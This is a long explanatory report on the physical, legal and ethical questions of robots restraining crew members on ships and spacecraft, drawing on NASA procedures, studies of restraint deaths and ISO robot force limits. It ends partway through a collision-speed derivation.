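# Robots that restrain people aboard crewed vessels: physical safety, human control and dignity

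## What does it mean for a robot to restrain someone on a vessel?

Restraint means using force, equipment or drugs to stop a person from making a movement they are attempting. Nurses, police officers and prison staff do this routinely, but the crews of ships, submarines, aircraft and spacecraft rarely do, and they must manage without the help that would arrive on land. A robot with arms could in principle take over part of the task. Whether it ever should, and within what limits, depends on how restraint affects the body, what the robot can do safely, who gives it orders, and what the restrained person is owed.

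Suppose that one member of a six-person crew, months from Earth, becomes acutely psychotic. She believes she will be safe outside, and she is pulling herself along the wall towards a hatch that opens onto vacuum. A robot that normally moves cargo is closer to her than any of her crewmates. No such case is on record, but a milder one is. *Expanding Ketamine Application for Treatment of Acute Suicidality in Long-Duration Spaceflight* (Kutz, Mistry and Dukes, 2025) describes a space shuttle payload specialist (a scientist or engineer who flies for one particular task) who spoke of "not going back" and was preoccupied with how the hatch opened. The problem was an adjustment disorder with depressive symptoms, not psychosis, and the crew and ground staff managed it together.

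### Four things the robot could do

If the robot closed its grippers around the woman's arm, it would be using physical restraint, which means holding a person's body, by hand or by robot, to stop a movement the person is trying to make. Winding tape around her wrists or throwing a net over her would be mechanical restraint, which limits movement with a device. Injecting her with a sedative would be chemical restraint if the main purpose were to control her behaviour. Shutting a door between her and the hatch would be confinement, which means keeping a person inside a space, or out of one, without holding them. In all four cases she is a non-cooperative person, a term that covers anyone who resists or ignores instructions and does not imply that they are wrong or ill.

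Hospitals make similar distinctions, but with human staff in mind. MedlinePlus' *Use of restraints*, a US government guide for patients, covers both devices that limit movement and holds by a carer. The Vermont Psychiatric Care Hospital's *Emergency Involuntary Procedures* separates restraint, seclusion and emergency involuntary medication, and defines a manual restraint as a hold "performed by staff". A robot's grip doesn't fit neatly as either a device or a hold by staff. The gripper is a device, but like a hand it pushes back when the person pushes, and unlike a strip of tape it can change its force from moment to moment. This report therefore classes it as physical restraint.

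Purpose matters as much as method in deciding what counts as restraint. NASA's *Emergency Medical Procedures Manual for the International Space Station (ISS)* (2016) directs crew members to inject 10 mg of diazepam (Valium) into the muscle of someone having a seizure, which is treatment. The same drug, injected the same way to stop a person from struggling, is chemical restraint. In spaceflight, "restrain" can also mean securing a patient for treatment. When a crewmate's heart stops, the others "restrain" the patient on a board called the Crew Medical Restraint System, because a weightless body would otherwise drift away from the person treating it. This is not restraint in the sense that raises the moral question, because an unconscious patient cannot resist. But a robot able to secure a patient for treatment would already have much of the hardware needed to secure one who objects.

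### What a vessel changes

On land, the sensible response to a dangerous person is often to move everyone else away and wait for the police or an ambulance, but aboard a vessel there may be nowhere to go. Everyone depends on one hull and, in a submarine or spacecraft, one supply of air, so a single person at the wrong valve can endanger them all. The hull also limits how the crew can respond. *NASA Has Plan If Astronauts "Lose It"*, a February 2007 Associated Press story carried by CBS News, ruled out firearms because a bullet could pierce the spacecraft, and a NASA spokesman saw no need for weapons on the station.

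Space crews may also have too few people to restrain someone safely. The *PJ MED OPS Handbook*, written for US Air Force pararescue teams, and the *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* both call for at least four people to hold a violent patient, along with a sedative injection. The space station had a crew of three in early 2007, which would have left two people to hold the third. A six-person Mars crew would leave five, but someone would also have to run the ship. The remaining crew may also be impaired, since NASA's *Behavioral Health Mishaps* (2023) links sleep loss, disrupted body clocks, fatigue and overwork to errors by flight and ground crews. The military minimum also assumes gravity, which lets people use their body weight to hold the patient. In orbit, each person first needs something to brace against. This shortage of people is the best practical reason to consider using a robot.

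After restraint and sedation, the next step in the pararescue handbook is urgent evacuation. This is feasible from the space station. We Report Space's *When the I.S.S. needs 911* estimates that a docked spacecraft could get an astronaut with appendicitis to an operating table within a few hours. The station's first medical evacuation came in 2026, after the astronaut Mike Fincke lost the ability to speak for about twenty minutes on 7 January while preparing for a spacewalk. *When Space Missions Become Medical Emergencies* (Howell, 2026) recounts how this brought the whole Crew-11 mission home early. Fincke was cooperative, but strapping a violent patient into a small capsule beside the people flying it would be harder. Elsewhere, an airliner can divert, but a ship in mid-ocean may be days from a hospital, Antarctic stations have no medical evacuation for part of the year, and a crew on its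 way to Mars cannot turn round.

Advice from the ground may also come late. NASA's medical standard treats real-time private conversations with the ground as an important part of psychological support, and most of the emergency procedures that NASA released in 2016 include a call to Mission Control for a private medical conference. The procedure for toxic exposure has separate steps for a crew that cannot reach Mission Control. Near Mars, a crew would normally be unable to talk to the ground in real time, because a radio signal takes roughly three to twenty-two minutes each way, while a person can cross a module in seconds.

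Strange behaviour aboard a vessel can have a physical cause, and because the crew share the same air, the people who want to restrain a crewmate may be affected too. In 1976 a Soviet crew left the Salyut-5 station early, complaining of an overwhelming acrid smell that later crews did not notice. Friedman and Bui (2017), in *A Psychiatric Formulary for Long-Duration Spaceflight*, raise the possibility of a shared delusion. Hallucinations were also reported aboard Salyut-7 in 1984, though the evidence is thin and comes from a Russian news service. One theory is that toxins in the station's atmosphere caused them. Neither explanation is proven. Army Ranger medics check for some physical causes before they restrain a patient. Their protocol has them measure blood oxygen, put sugar under the patient's tongue in case of low blood glucose, and take a core temperature. A robot that knew only that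 a crewmate was "psychotic" would skip these checks and might restrain someone who was right about a leak.

### How often would a crew need it?

Kutz and colleagues found that nobody on a NASA mission has yet needed emergency drug treatment for acute agitation, depression or suicidality. Milder symptoms are common. Across 89 shuttle missions, 208 crew members reported a total of 34 behavioural symptoms, mostly anxiety and irritability. Astronauts may underreport symptoms because they have reason to fear for their flight status. "What astronaut is going to tell you they're feeling homicidal?" asked Patricia Santy, a former NASA psychiatrist, in the 2007 story.

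Estimates of psychiatric risk on longer missions differ greatly. Friedman and Bui cite a calculation by the researcher Jack Stuster, who used Antarctic data to model a six-person Mars mission of 661 days. He assumed that psychiatric problems serious enough to require hospital care on Earth would occur at a rate of 6 per cent per person per year in transit and 2 per cent on the Martian surface, and he arrived at 0.626. This is best read as the expected number of cases per mission, since six people would spend a total of about 10.9 person-years on the mission, and 6 per cent of that is 0.65. If cases arise independently, the chance of at least one is a little under a half. NASA's Integrated Medical Model gives a far lower rate for psychiatric emergencies, between 0.000087 and 0.000324 per person-year. Even at the higher rate, there would be about one emergency in 280 such missions.

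The two figures measure different things. Stuster counted serious illness of any kind, most of which would never require force. The NASA model included only incapacitating emergencies caused by anxiety or depression, which excluded psychosis, the condition in the hatch case. Nobody has measured how often a crew would need to restrain someone, but the true rate probably lies between the two figures.

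When danger is rare, a robot that decides for itself when to restrain people could easily restrain more harmless people than dangerous ones. If a robot wrongly judged a crew member to be dangerous and restrained them once in a thousand days, it would make about 0.66 wrongful holds over 661 days. That is as many as the number of serious illnesses on Stuster's estimate, and nearly two hundred times the number of emergencies on NASA's. The error rate is invented, but the same reasoning applies to any rare danger.

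### What crews do now

In a case like that of the woman at the hatch, NASA's plan is for the crew to restrain the patient with tape. According to the 2007 story, NASA and its Russian counterpart wrote the station's checklist for behavioural emergencies in 2001, and it fills five pages of a 1,051-page medical document. *How To Calm a Jittery Astronaut* (Cowing, 2015), published on the journalist Keith Cowing's independent site NASA Watch, contains the closest publicly available extract to the original wording. It quotes from two procedures, one for a suicidal crew member and one for acute psychosis. The crew put grey tape around the patient's wrists and ankles and a bungee cord around the torso, then give 5 mg of Valium by mouth. They are told to "Talk with the patient while you are restraining him", and to explain what they are doing and that the restraint is there to keep the patient safe.

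According to the Associated Press account, once the patient is tied, the crew offer Haldol, an antipsychotic, and Valium by mouth. If the patient refuses, they can inject the drugs into the arm. Someone stays to monitor the patient's vital signs. The checklist does not cover what happens after that. NASA's spokesman said that the agency, a flight surgeon on the ground and the commander in space would decide case by case whether to send the person home.

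Using tape, cord and then pills thus combines mechanical and chemical restraint, and the line between treatment and force falls within that sequence. The Vermont hospital counts medication as voluntary only if the patient takes it without verbal or physical coercion. An astronaut with taped wrists who swallows a tablet, knowing that the alternative is an injection, has hardly been free to refuse.

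The extract also begins with the patient already within reach. It gives no technique for catching someone who is fighting, and the Associated Press concluded that crews might have to rely largely on brute strength. A robot might do the catching, but crewmates would still have to be beside it to do the talking, explaining and watching.

It is unclear how closely the checklist reflects current practice. Cowing (2007), in *AP Rediscovers Existing NASA Medical Documents; Smoking Gun Omits Sources*, pointed out that his site had carried excerpts seven years earlier, which would place some version of the text before the 2001 date. He also disputed the claim that the station had no weapons, because the Russian Soyuz craft docked there carried a survival gun at the time. In response to a freedom of information request for the station's emergency medical manual, NASA released eight emergency procedures,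 from choking to seizures, none of which dealt with psychosis. NASA may have dropped the psychosis procedure, or it may be in another part of the medical checklist. The drugs have changed. Kutz and colleagues describe a station medical kit with injectable diazepam and ziprasidone, a newer antipsychotic, for extreme agitation. Injectable ketamine is also available, mainly for sedation during medical procedures. Emotional support and careful observation come before drugs.

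Private crews have made similar preparations. Futurism, citing an Axios podcast, reported that Inspiration4, the SpaceX flight that took four private citizens into orbit in 2021, carried zip ties and sedating medication in case someone became a danger to themselves or others. Chris Sembroski, one of the four, said figuratively that the chance of needing them was under one per cent. The US military has a comparable protocol for restraining or confining violent and mentally unstable crew members on nuclear submarines.

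Shuttle commanders have also used a simpler measure, padlocking the hatch on missions in 1985 and 1995 because they did not know the scientists aboard very well. Locking a hatch requires no physical contact, and nobody has to judge anyone's state of mind during a crisis. But it adds a risk in a fire or collision, when the crew may need to open the hatch quickly.

### When is restraint lawful?

Having tape and sedatives aboard does not settle when anyone may use them. The Restraint Reduction Network's *Restraint and human rights* sets out a compact version of the standard that applies in British health care, social care and schools under the Human Rights Act. Restraint must be necessary: significant harm is imminent, and the risk of holding back is greater than the risk of stepping in. It must also be proportionate, which in law means that it has to

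- serve a sufficiently important aim,
- have a rational connection to that aim,
- intrude as little as possible, and
- strike a fair balance between the person's rights and those of others.

These rules do not govern a spacecraft or a ship on the high seas, where the commander's legal powers have a different origin, but their structure can still be applied there. The hatch case shows how much each part can rule out. Saving six lives is clearly an important enough aim, but the rational connection is less certain. If cabin pressure already holds the hatch shut, or a lock secures the handle, gripping the woman protects nobody from the vacuum. Least intrusion, often called the rule of least restrictive means, forbids the grip if closing an inner door or sending a trusted crewmate to talk to her would avert the danger in time. Fair balance rules out some holds that pass every other part. For example,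 a robot should not break a person's arm to save equipment the crew can do without.

The network's example is a child who runs into a road. If a car is coming, an adult should physically stop the child, and failing to act could be negligent. If the road is empty, the adult may not need to intervene. Even when the danger is real, pinning the child to the ground could be excessive. This example is hard for a robot because the child's movement is the same each time and only the surroundings differ. Detecting that someone is heading for a hatch is relatively easy, but the robot, or the person directing it, must also know whether the hatch can open, who is on the other side, and what alternatives to restraint might work.

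Restraint has to last for the shortest time possible, so the reasons for it must be reassessed for as long as it continues. Once the woman is two modules away and calm, the danger that justified the grip has gone. A robot that cannot tell when to let go would therefore stop meeting the tests after a few seconds.

Long confinement on a vessel conflicts with these standards. The network regards enforced isolation as harmful and without therapeutic value, and holds that no confinement should last more than 15 days. Until the practice ends, it wants anyone in isolation to have natural light, private sanitation and meaningful human contact. The network is a campaigning body, and its position is stricter than much existing practice. But a crew five months from the nearest hospital could not meet it by locking someone in a cabin and waiting. On a long voyage, the crew needs a plan for using the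 period of restraint to treat the person and bring them back into a group that cannot do without them.

### What robots do today

Police and security robots offer little guidance so far. The robots that direct traffic in the Chinese city of Hangzhou in 2026 have no power of arrest. Singapore plans to use humanoid robots in police and prison work, where staff sometimes have to hold people, but the plan does not show how they would behave when somebody fights them. Legal power is also separate from physical ability, since a robot with no authority to detain anyone may still be strong enough to trap an arm by accident, and one with official backing may be unable to hold a struggling adult.

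Manufacturers' demonstrations need similar caution, because the person being gripped or netted has normally agreed to take part, knows what is coming and can call a halt. A demonstration can show that the mechanism works, but not what happens to someone who is terrified, twisting and short of breath. No record has come to light of a robot in regular service holding or netting a person against their will, or of a trial in which a robot restrained someone who was truly resisting. Police forces and manufacturers do not publish everything, so either may have happened without being reported. Without such records, nobody can cite an injury rate, a failure rate or a success rate.

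Any judgement about the robot at the hatch therefore has to draw on related fields. Doctors and coroners have studied the injuries and deaths that occur when people restrain people. Engineers have worked out how hard a machine may press on a human body. Researchers have observed how people respond to robots that touch them or give them orders, and lawyers have long experience of force and command at sea and in the air. None of this work quite fits the case, because hospital patients are restrained under gravity with a medical team in the building, factory workers want to move away from the robot and usually can, and the law of command developed when every order to seize someone was given to a human, who could refuse it.

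## How does restraint injure and kill people?

Most injuries from restraint are minor, such as bruises and grazes, but a small number of people die during a hold or soon after it, often without any wound that could account for the death. The best-supported explanation involves blood chemistry and the mechanics of breathing, and it implies that a robot's grip could kill someone without leaving a mark.

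### From struggle to cardiac arrest

Muscles working at full effort release large amounts of carbon dioxide, and they produce lactic acid because they need energy faster than the oxygen supply allows. Carbon dioxide forms an acid when it dissolves in blood, so both make the blood steadily more acidic. The body's quickest defence is to breathe harder, which removes carbon dioxide. A resting adult breathes 4 to 6 litres of air a minute. *Incidents of sudden death during restraint of agitated individuals in Sweden* (Tyr, Lindeman and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a person struggling with all their strength may need as much as 80 to 100 litres a minute, which leaves almost no capacity to breathe harder.

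Prone restraint, which means holding a person face down, makes it harder to breathe deeply because the ribs and belly have to push against the floor and the weight of anyone kneeling on the back. Pressure on the trunk can also squeeze the large vein that returns blood from the legs and abdomen, so the heart has less blood to pump. When the person can't breathe enough, carbon dioxide builds up in the lungs and takes up space that oxygen would otherwise fill. The blood becomes more acidic and carries less oxygen, and the heart may eventually stop. The trapped carbon dioxide also makes the person desperate for air, so they struggle harder, which produces more acid.

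Mechanical asphyxia occurs when a person can't breathe adequately because outside pressure stops their chest or abdomen from moving. Someone who can still say "I can't breathe" may be getting only a fraction of the air they need, because speaking those words takes little air. Tyr and colleagues point out that simple suffocation fits many restraint deaths poorly, because people have collapsed moments after speaking and prompt resuscitation has often failed to revive them. Blood that was already dangerously acidic would help explain both.

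### The Swedish deaths

Tyr and colleagues searched Sweden's national forensic database for every sudden death during the restraint of an agitated person between 1992 and 2024, and found 52. All but two of the dead were men, their average age was 37, and two-thirds were overweight or obese. Police alone carried out 31 of the restraints, and the rest involved security guards, prison guards, nurses or members of the public. In 47 cases, or 90 per cent, the person was mainly face down. Report writers mentioned pressure or a hold on the body in 34 cases, most often on the back, but mentioned none in 17. Either they left it out, or lying face down after a violent struggle can be enough to kill without it.

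The researchers report stimulants in 36 cases (69 per cent), but seven of those people had taken only other kinds of drugs, such as diazepam, cannabis or morphine. The individual results show amphetamines, cocaine or methylphenidate in 29 cases (56 per cent). Stimulants may contribute to death by overriding the fatigue that normally makes a person stop before exertion becomes dangerous. Deaths also occur without them, since nine of the people who died had neither alcohol nor any of these drugs in their blood.

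Hospital staff had measured the gases and acidity of arterial blood in 15 of the dead while resuscitation was still under way, on average 53 minutes after the struggle began. The median pH was 6.5, against a normal range of 7.35 to 7.45, which means the blood had about eight times the normal concentration of acid. Median lactate, a marker of lactic acid, was 30 millimoles per litre, compared with no more than 2.2 in a healthy person at rest. Carbon dioxide was more than twice its normal level.

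Any cardiac arrest makes the blood acidic, so the Swedish cases should be compared with people whose hearts stopped for other reasons. In studies of such patients, the median pH during resuscitation ranged from 6.83 to 7.07. One group of 51 had been in cardiac arrest for a median of two hours, far longer than the Swedish patients could have been, yet their blood was much less acidic. This suggests that much of the acid in the Swedish cases formed during the struggle, before the heart stopped.

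From this, the researchers propose a two-phase model that builds on a hypothesis other doctors published in 1999. In the "priming phase", extreme exertion leaves a person dependent on their full breathing and circulation. In the "tipping phase", restraint reduces one or both, and the system fails. They accept that they have not proved this sequence and that proof may never be possible. They argue less cautiously that without delirium there is no priming phase, and so no danger from routine holds. Their series included only agitated people who died, so it cannot show what would have happened to calmer people.

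The Swedish death data also cannot show how likely any particular restraint is to kill, because they leave out the people who survived. Calculating that risk requires the total number of people whom police, guards and nurses restrained over the same years. The finding that 90 per cent of the deaths involved prone restraint has the same weakness. If 90 per cent of all forceful restraints were prone, that share of deaths would be expected even if position made no difference. If only 10 per cent were prone, a prone hold would be 81 times as likely to kill as any other.

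A few studies count people who survived restraint as well as those who died. Kersting, Hirsch and Steinert (2019), in *Physical Harm and Death in the Context of Coercive Measures*, reviewed 67 studies of physical harm to psychiatric patients. One covered 3,564 people in police custody in Canada, one of whom died, while lying face up. A US psychiatric hospital recorded 1,403 mechanical restraints over five years without a death, although a true rate as high as about one in 470 could produce that result by chance. Death under restraint is evidently rare on average. But most people in such counts were not fighting to the point of collapse, and the average does not show the risk to those who were. A crew would be most likely to want a robot's help with someone in that state.

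Training may reduce the danger. After Osmo Vallo died under restraint in 1995, the Swedish police academy began teaching recruits about asphyxia in 1997. Such deaths fell from an average of 2.5 a year in the 1990s to about one a year in the following two decades. They have risen again since 2020, to 2.4 a year, but the numbers are too small to show what caused either change.

### What healthy volunteers could not show

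Swedish pathologists have attributed deaths that happened in similar ways to very different causes. They named positional or traumatic asphyxia as the main cause in 23 of the 52 cases, stimulant poisoning in nine, heart and circulatory disease in eight and exhaustion in six. Much of the wider dispute concerns a set of laboratory experiments, which Fischer and Jukola (2026) examine as philosophers of science in *Studying asphyxiation in the lab*.

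In the earliest experiment, published in 1988, ten adults exercised gently and then lay face down with their wrists and ankles bound together behind their backs, a position often called a hogtie. Their heart rate and blood oxygen took longer than usual to recover. In 1997 another team, led by Theodore Chan, ran a similar test. The position restricted the volunteers' lung function, but the team judged that it made no clinically relevant difference to their oxygen levels or breathing. The team later placed weights of 25 and 50 pounds (about 11 and 23 kilograms) on volunteers' backs and again found no shortage of oxygen.

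Researchers can interpret the same data as reassuring or worrying. Kersting and colleagues describe a British experiment by John Parkes on 13 people as showing that prone restraint delayed the heart's recovery. *Physical restraint within the prehospital Emergency Medical Care Environment* (McDowall, Makkink and Jarman, 2023), a review of restraint by ambulance crews, lists what appears to be the same experiment among those that found only clinically insignificant changes. A slower recovery may well be insignificant in a healthy person who has just used an exercise bike, but it could be more serious in someone close to collapse.

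The volunteers were far from collapse. In several experiments they cycled at about 175 watts for four minutes, or until they reached roughly 85 per cent of their maximum heart rate. Tyr and colleagues classify this as moderate exercise, which keeps lactate below about 4 millimoles per litre. A 30-second all-out sprint can raise lactate above 15, and a hard 2-kilometre rowing race can lower blood pH to around 6.8. No ethics committee should let researchers exhaust volunteers that much and then restrict their breathing. The weights were also light. An adult standing on someone's back would apply three or four times the heavier weight used.

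Fischer and Jukola argue that one experiment in which a position harms somebody is enough to show that it can cause harm, but showing that it cannot would mean testing every relevant weight and every relevant combination of exhaustion, drugs, obesity and illness. When researchers tried the hogtie on people with chronic lung disease, some tolerated it and others got worse, so it isn't safe to assume that results from healthy people apply to people who are ill. Fischer and Jukola say that using a design that could only reveal danger to argue that a position is safe is "false advertising", whether intended or not.

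Trials of a restraint robot on healthy volunteers would have the same problem. An injury would reveal a danger, but a hundred holds without one would not show that the robot was safe to use on someone who had been fighting for ten minutes.

### The rejected diagnosis of "excited delirium"

The volunteer experiments mattered in court because they supported an argument by elimination. If restraint could not have suffocated someone, and the autopsy revealed no other cause, the person must have died of "excited delirium", a supposed syndrome of extreme agitation that was fatal in itself. *'Excited Delirium', acute behavioural disturbance, death and diagnosis* (McGuinness and Lipsedge, 2022) traces the idea to Miami in the 1980s, where the psychiatrist David Fishbain and the pathologist Charles Wetli described deaths among cocaine users. Fishbain and Wetli applied "delirium", already a medical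 term for acute confusion with an underlying physical cause, to intoxicated people who behaved violently.

In 1985, Charles Wetli and David Fishbain published a study of excited delirium in seven recreational cocaine users, six of whom had died in police custody. Four had been hogtied, and the average level of cocaine in the users' blood was too low to kill. Wetli also used the term to explain the deaths of 32 Black women in Miami, blaming cocaine combined with sex. The police later concluded that a serial killer had asphyxiated the women. Over the following decades, expert witnesses extended the diagnosis to people who had taken no drugs, and defence lawyers used it to play down the role of force by police.

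The American Psychiatric Association and the World Health Organization never recognised excited delirium. According to Tyr and colleagues, the US medical examiners' association and the American colleges of pathologists and emergency physicians have recently withdrawn their support for it. But severe agitation with delirium does occur, and doctors widely agree that it raises the risk of death under restraint. Tyr and colleagues therefore argue that both the restraint and the person's condition play a part in these deaths.

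How people explain deaths under restraint affects what they do during a hold. They have good reason to loosen their grip if they see a medical emergency that pressure will make worse, but little reason if they believe that an agitated person is already dying of a syndrome. A crew that programmed a robot to recognise "excited delirium" would risk building that discredited view into the machine.

### Michael Virgil

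Michael Virgil, a 35-year-old Californian, boarded the cruise ship Navigator of the Seas in Los Angeles on 13 December 2024 with his fiancée, Connie Aguilar. He died that evening after crew members restrained him. Miami Herald's *33 drinks led to the death of a cruise passenger* (2025) draws on the autopsy report and on the lawsuit that Aguilar filed a year later against the operator, Royal Caribbean. The lawsuit presents one side's case, so it carries less weight than the autopsy report, which contains a public official's findings.

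The Los Angeles County medical examiner's office recorded that Virgil had behaved violently and threateningly, shouting at guests and security staff. It also reviewed the ship's video, and Aguilar's lawyers quote that review in the lawsuit. At 6.07 pm Virgil appeared to charge at the security staff and ended up on the floor of a large stairwell. About five guards were on top of him as he lay prone, some of them standing on him, possibly with their full body weight. He stopped moving after three minutes. According to the autopsy report, he was still breathing and had a pulse. The recorded time of death was 8.32 pm, nearly two and a half hours after the restraint began.

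The examiner classified the death as a homicide and concluded that the use of force "directly contributed to the physiological conditions leading to death". In an autopsy report, homicide means that another person's actions caused the death, not that anyone committed a crime. The FBI investigated, and a spokesperson told the Miami Herald in December 2025 that no one had been charged.

Aguilar's lawyers allege that the crew served Virgil at least 33 alcoholic drinks, used several cans of pepper spray and, at a senior officer's request, injected him with haloperidol, the antipsychotic named in NASA's older checklist. They also allege that pressure on his back and torso starved him of oxygen, which led in turn to respiratory failure, unstable circulation and cardiac arrest. KTVU's *Royal Caribbean passenger who died was served 33 drinks, according to lawsuit* (2025) adds the allegation that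 guards used zip ties and handcuffs. It quotes a lawyer for the family who blamed "mechanical asphyxiation", which is the lawyer's summary and not a quotation from the autopsy. Legal Newsline's *Family*, which also describes the complaint, includes a claim that the ship's medical care was inadequate.

These allegations are unlikely to be tested at trial. *Royal Caribbean Settles Suit Over Alcohol-Related Death* (Kang, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a Florida federal judge had approved a settlement in a lawsuit with the same facts. A settlement does not establish which side was right.

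Like the Swedish cases, Virgil's death involved an intoxicated and agitated man, a struggle, a prone hold and weight on the back. The timing is less typical, because the Swedish patients generally lost consciousness and their pulse during or shortly after the struggle. If the lawyers are right about the haloperidol, the drug may also have contributed. The examiner could conclude that force contributed to the death without determining how much each factor mattered.

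### Why stillness is a warning

A person who stops struggling while being held down may be exhausted, unconscious or close to cardiac arrest. The people holding them want the struggle to stop, and naturally take stillness as a sign that the person has given in. Virgil was breathing and had a pulse three minutes into the hold, but that did not mean he was out of danger.

A person who keeps struggling may also be in danger. McDowall and colleagues found that guidance for ambulance crews treats severe agitation that persists under restraint as an immediate emergency. Someone trying to lift their chest off the floor to breathe can look like someone attacking the people holding them.

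A robot that relied on force sensors in its arms would have particular trouble telling resistance from a struggle to breathe. If its designers programmed it to answer resistance with more force, it would tighten its grip as the person fought for air. If they defined success as an end to resistance, it would register success when a dying person stopped moving. An oxygen sensor on the person's finger would help, but it doesn't measure acid or carbon dioxide in the blood.

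Combat sports show how holds can be made safer. Tyr and colleagues note that wrestlers and judo fighters can finish a match with lactate levels of 10 to 15 millimoles per litre, yet no deaths of this kind are on record. The athletes remain fully conscious, and the hold ends as soon as one of them yields or the referee steps in. A person restrained by guards has no agreed way to yield, and the guards may dismiss a plea for air as a trick. The physiology suggests that when a restrained person says they cannot breathe or suddenly goes still, the guard or robot should immediately take all pressure off the trunk, then check whether the person is conscious and breathing.

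### Straps, sedatives and fear

Physical restraint causes far more injuries than deaths. Kersting and colleagues collected figures from British mental health services, where patients were injured in about 1 per cent of incidents in a very large national data set and 4 per cent in a smaller study. Staff injury rates were higher, at 3 and 17 per cent respectively. A robot could spare the crew such injuries, which is a real argument for using one, but these figures do not show that the patient would be any safer.

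Straps avoid putting the weight of several people on one body, but they have other dangers, especially over time. A person who cannot move may develop a blood clot in the leg, which can travel to the lungs and kill. In a Japanese study, 21 of 181 restrained patients developed deep clots even though all of them had received preventive treatment. A Belgian study found no clots among 138 restrained patients. The Japanese doctors may have found more because they searched more thoroughly, using ultrasound. One patient in the review died of a clot after a single day in restraints, and several others died after five to eight days. A crew that kept someone strapped down for most of a week, waiting for a psychosis to pass, would be taking this risk far from a hospital.

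Straps can also strangle people. *Hospital Restraints* (Scalise, Cordasco and colleagues, 2022) describes a 60-year-old man with Down syndrome whom nurses at an Italian psychiatric clinic found dead between his bed and the floor. The clinic tied its patients to their beds at night. His belt was rigid, and its metal lock opened only with a magnetic key. He had probably tried to get out of bed, and the belt had tightened around his chest and neck while nobody was watching. Kersting and colleagues conclude that constant one-to-one supervision can prevent strangulation, although it cannot remove the risk of clots. A robot could keep watch without tiring, but the Italian death also suggests that opening a restraint should never depend on a single key, person or working computer.

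Sedatives can also cause harm. In an Australian study of 132 involuntary patients who received drugs through a vein, 37 per cent developed painful muscle spasms and 8 per cent had low blood pressure. For a person in the priming phase, the greater worry is that some sedatives slow breathing just when the body most needs it. This concern is an inference from physiology. Drugs given during restraint cannot explain most of the Swedish deaths, since the records mention a sedative in only one case. Withholding sedation also carries a risk, because the person may go on struggling. Ambulance guidance recommends sedation in that situation, but assumes that someone trained can watch the patient's breathing afterwards.

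There is much less evidence on psychological harm. Only two of the 30 articles in the review by McDowall and colleagues dealt with what patients had felt. Those patients reported fear, stigma and a sense of being treated like criminals. Some described the experience as traumatic and said they trusted ambulance staff less afterwards. The larger review by Kersting and colleagues excluded studies that covered only psychological harm, and neither review shows how often lasting trauma follows restraint. Lost trust would probably matter more aboard a small vessel, where a crew member cannot avoid the people who held them down and may soon have to rely on them in an emergency.

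The evidence on physical harm is also limited. Most of the 67 studies that Kersting and colleagues found describe single cases or small groups, and the only two randomised trials involved 13 and six healthy people. Such reports show that clots, strangulation and cardiac arrest can happen, but they seldom show how often. Locking someone in a room has been studied even less, so the shortage of reported injuries does not prove that it is safe.

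### What changes without gravity

Ships, submarines and aircraft operate under normal gravity, so the findings from land apply to them directly. The effects of restraint on the body in orbit must be inferred. The person's own weight would not press their chest against a floor, and a crewmate floating on top of them would add no load, so one of the main dangers of prone restraint would disappear. On Mars, where gravity is a little over a third of Earth's, that danger would be smaller but would remain.

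A strap around the chest, however, squeezes just as hard in orbit as on Earth. A crewmate with their feet against one wall could push with their legs and pin a person against the opposite wall, with a force equal to their own weight on Earth or greater. A robot bolted to a rail could do the same with its arm. Limiting the robot's overall force would not remove the danger, because a moderate push that an arm or leg could tolerate might still stop the ribs from expanding. It therefore seems safest to keep the robot's grip, and every strap, away from the chest, abdomen and neck.

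In weightlessness, warm breath does not rise away from the face, so where ventilation is poor, exhaled carbon dioxide can collect around the head. Someone held with their face close to a wall might breathe it back in just when they most need to get rid of it.

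## Can a robot hold a struggling person without injuring them?

A robot that avoids gripping the chest, abdomen and neck is left with the arms and legs. Engineers have agreed on limits for how hard a robot may press on each of these, but they designed the limits for factories, where contact is usually accidental and the worker moves away. No comparable limits for restraint were found, so the factory limits are a natural starting point. They allow only a weak hold, and they don't cover several ways a hold can cause harm.

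### How hard a factory robot may press

Most industrial robots work behind fences. For robots that share a workspace with people, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical specification in 2016, ISO/TS 15066, with four methods of keeping workers safe. The method relevant to holding a person is power and force limiting, which allows contact but caps its force, pressure and energy. ISO carried this method over unchanged into Annex M of its revised standard, ISO 10218-2:2025 (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026). The revised standard no longer treats a robot as "collaborative" in itself, only particular uses of it. A robot that safely hands over screws is therefore not approved on that basis for gripping wrists, even if it needs no new hardware.

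The pressure limits come from a study in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person first felt pain. According to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German social accident insurance body that commissioned the study, the limit for each place is the third quartile of the results. About three-quarters of the volunteers therefore felt pain at or below the limit. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and mark the onset of injuries too slight to reach the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to rank wounds.

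Any contact must stay within both limits. The table gives the limits for slow or sustained pressure, which engineers call quasi-static contact. Force is in newtons (N), and the third column shows the mass that would weigh that much on Earth.

| Body region | Force limit | Equivalent weight | Peak pressure limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 7 kg | 110 N/cm² |
| Neck (sides and nape) | 150 N | 15 kg | 140–210 N/cm² |
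| Chest | 140 N | 14 kg | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 11 kg | 140 N/cm² |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 21 kg | 160–210 N/cm² |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 N | 15 kg | 190–220 N/cm² |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 16 kg | 180–190 N/cm² |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 22 kg | 220–250 N/cm² |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 13 kg | 210–220 N/cm² |

For transient contact, an impact lasting less than half a second, the limits double everywhere except on the head and face. A collision that traps a body part has to meet both sets of limits in turn. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), for example, uses a limit of 280 N for the first half-second and 140 N after that.

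### How fast it may move

A robot reaching for someone collides with them before it can hold them, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. They model the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has effective mass $m_R$ and moves at speed $v$ towards a body part that has effective mass $m_H$ and starts at rest. The spring represents soft tissue, and its stiffness $k$ is the force needed per unit of compression.

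When the tissue is at its most compressed, the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that speed is $m_R v/(m_R+m_H)$. The two together now have less kinetic energy than the robot brought to the collision, and the difference has gone into the tissue:

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2=\frac{F^2}{2k}$$

Here $F$ is the force on the tissue at that moment. Setting it to the permitted maximum, $F_{max}$, and solving for speed gives

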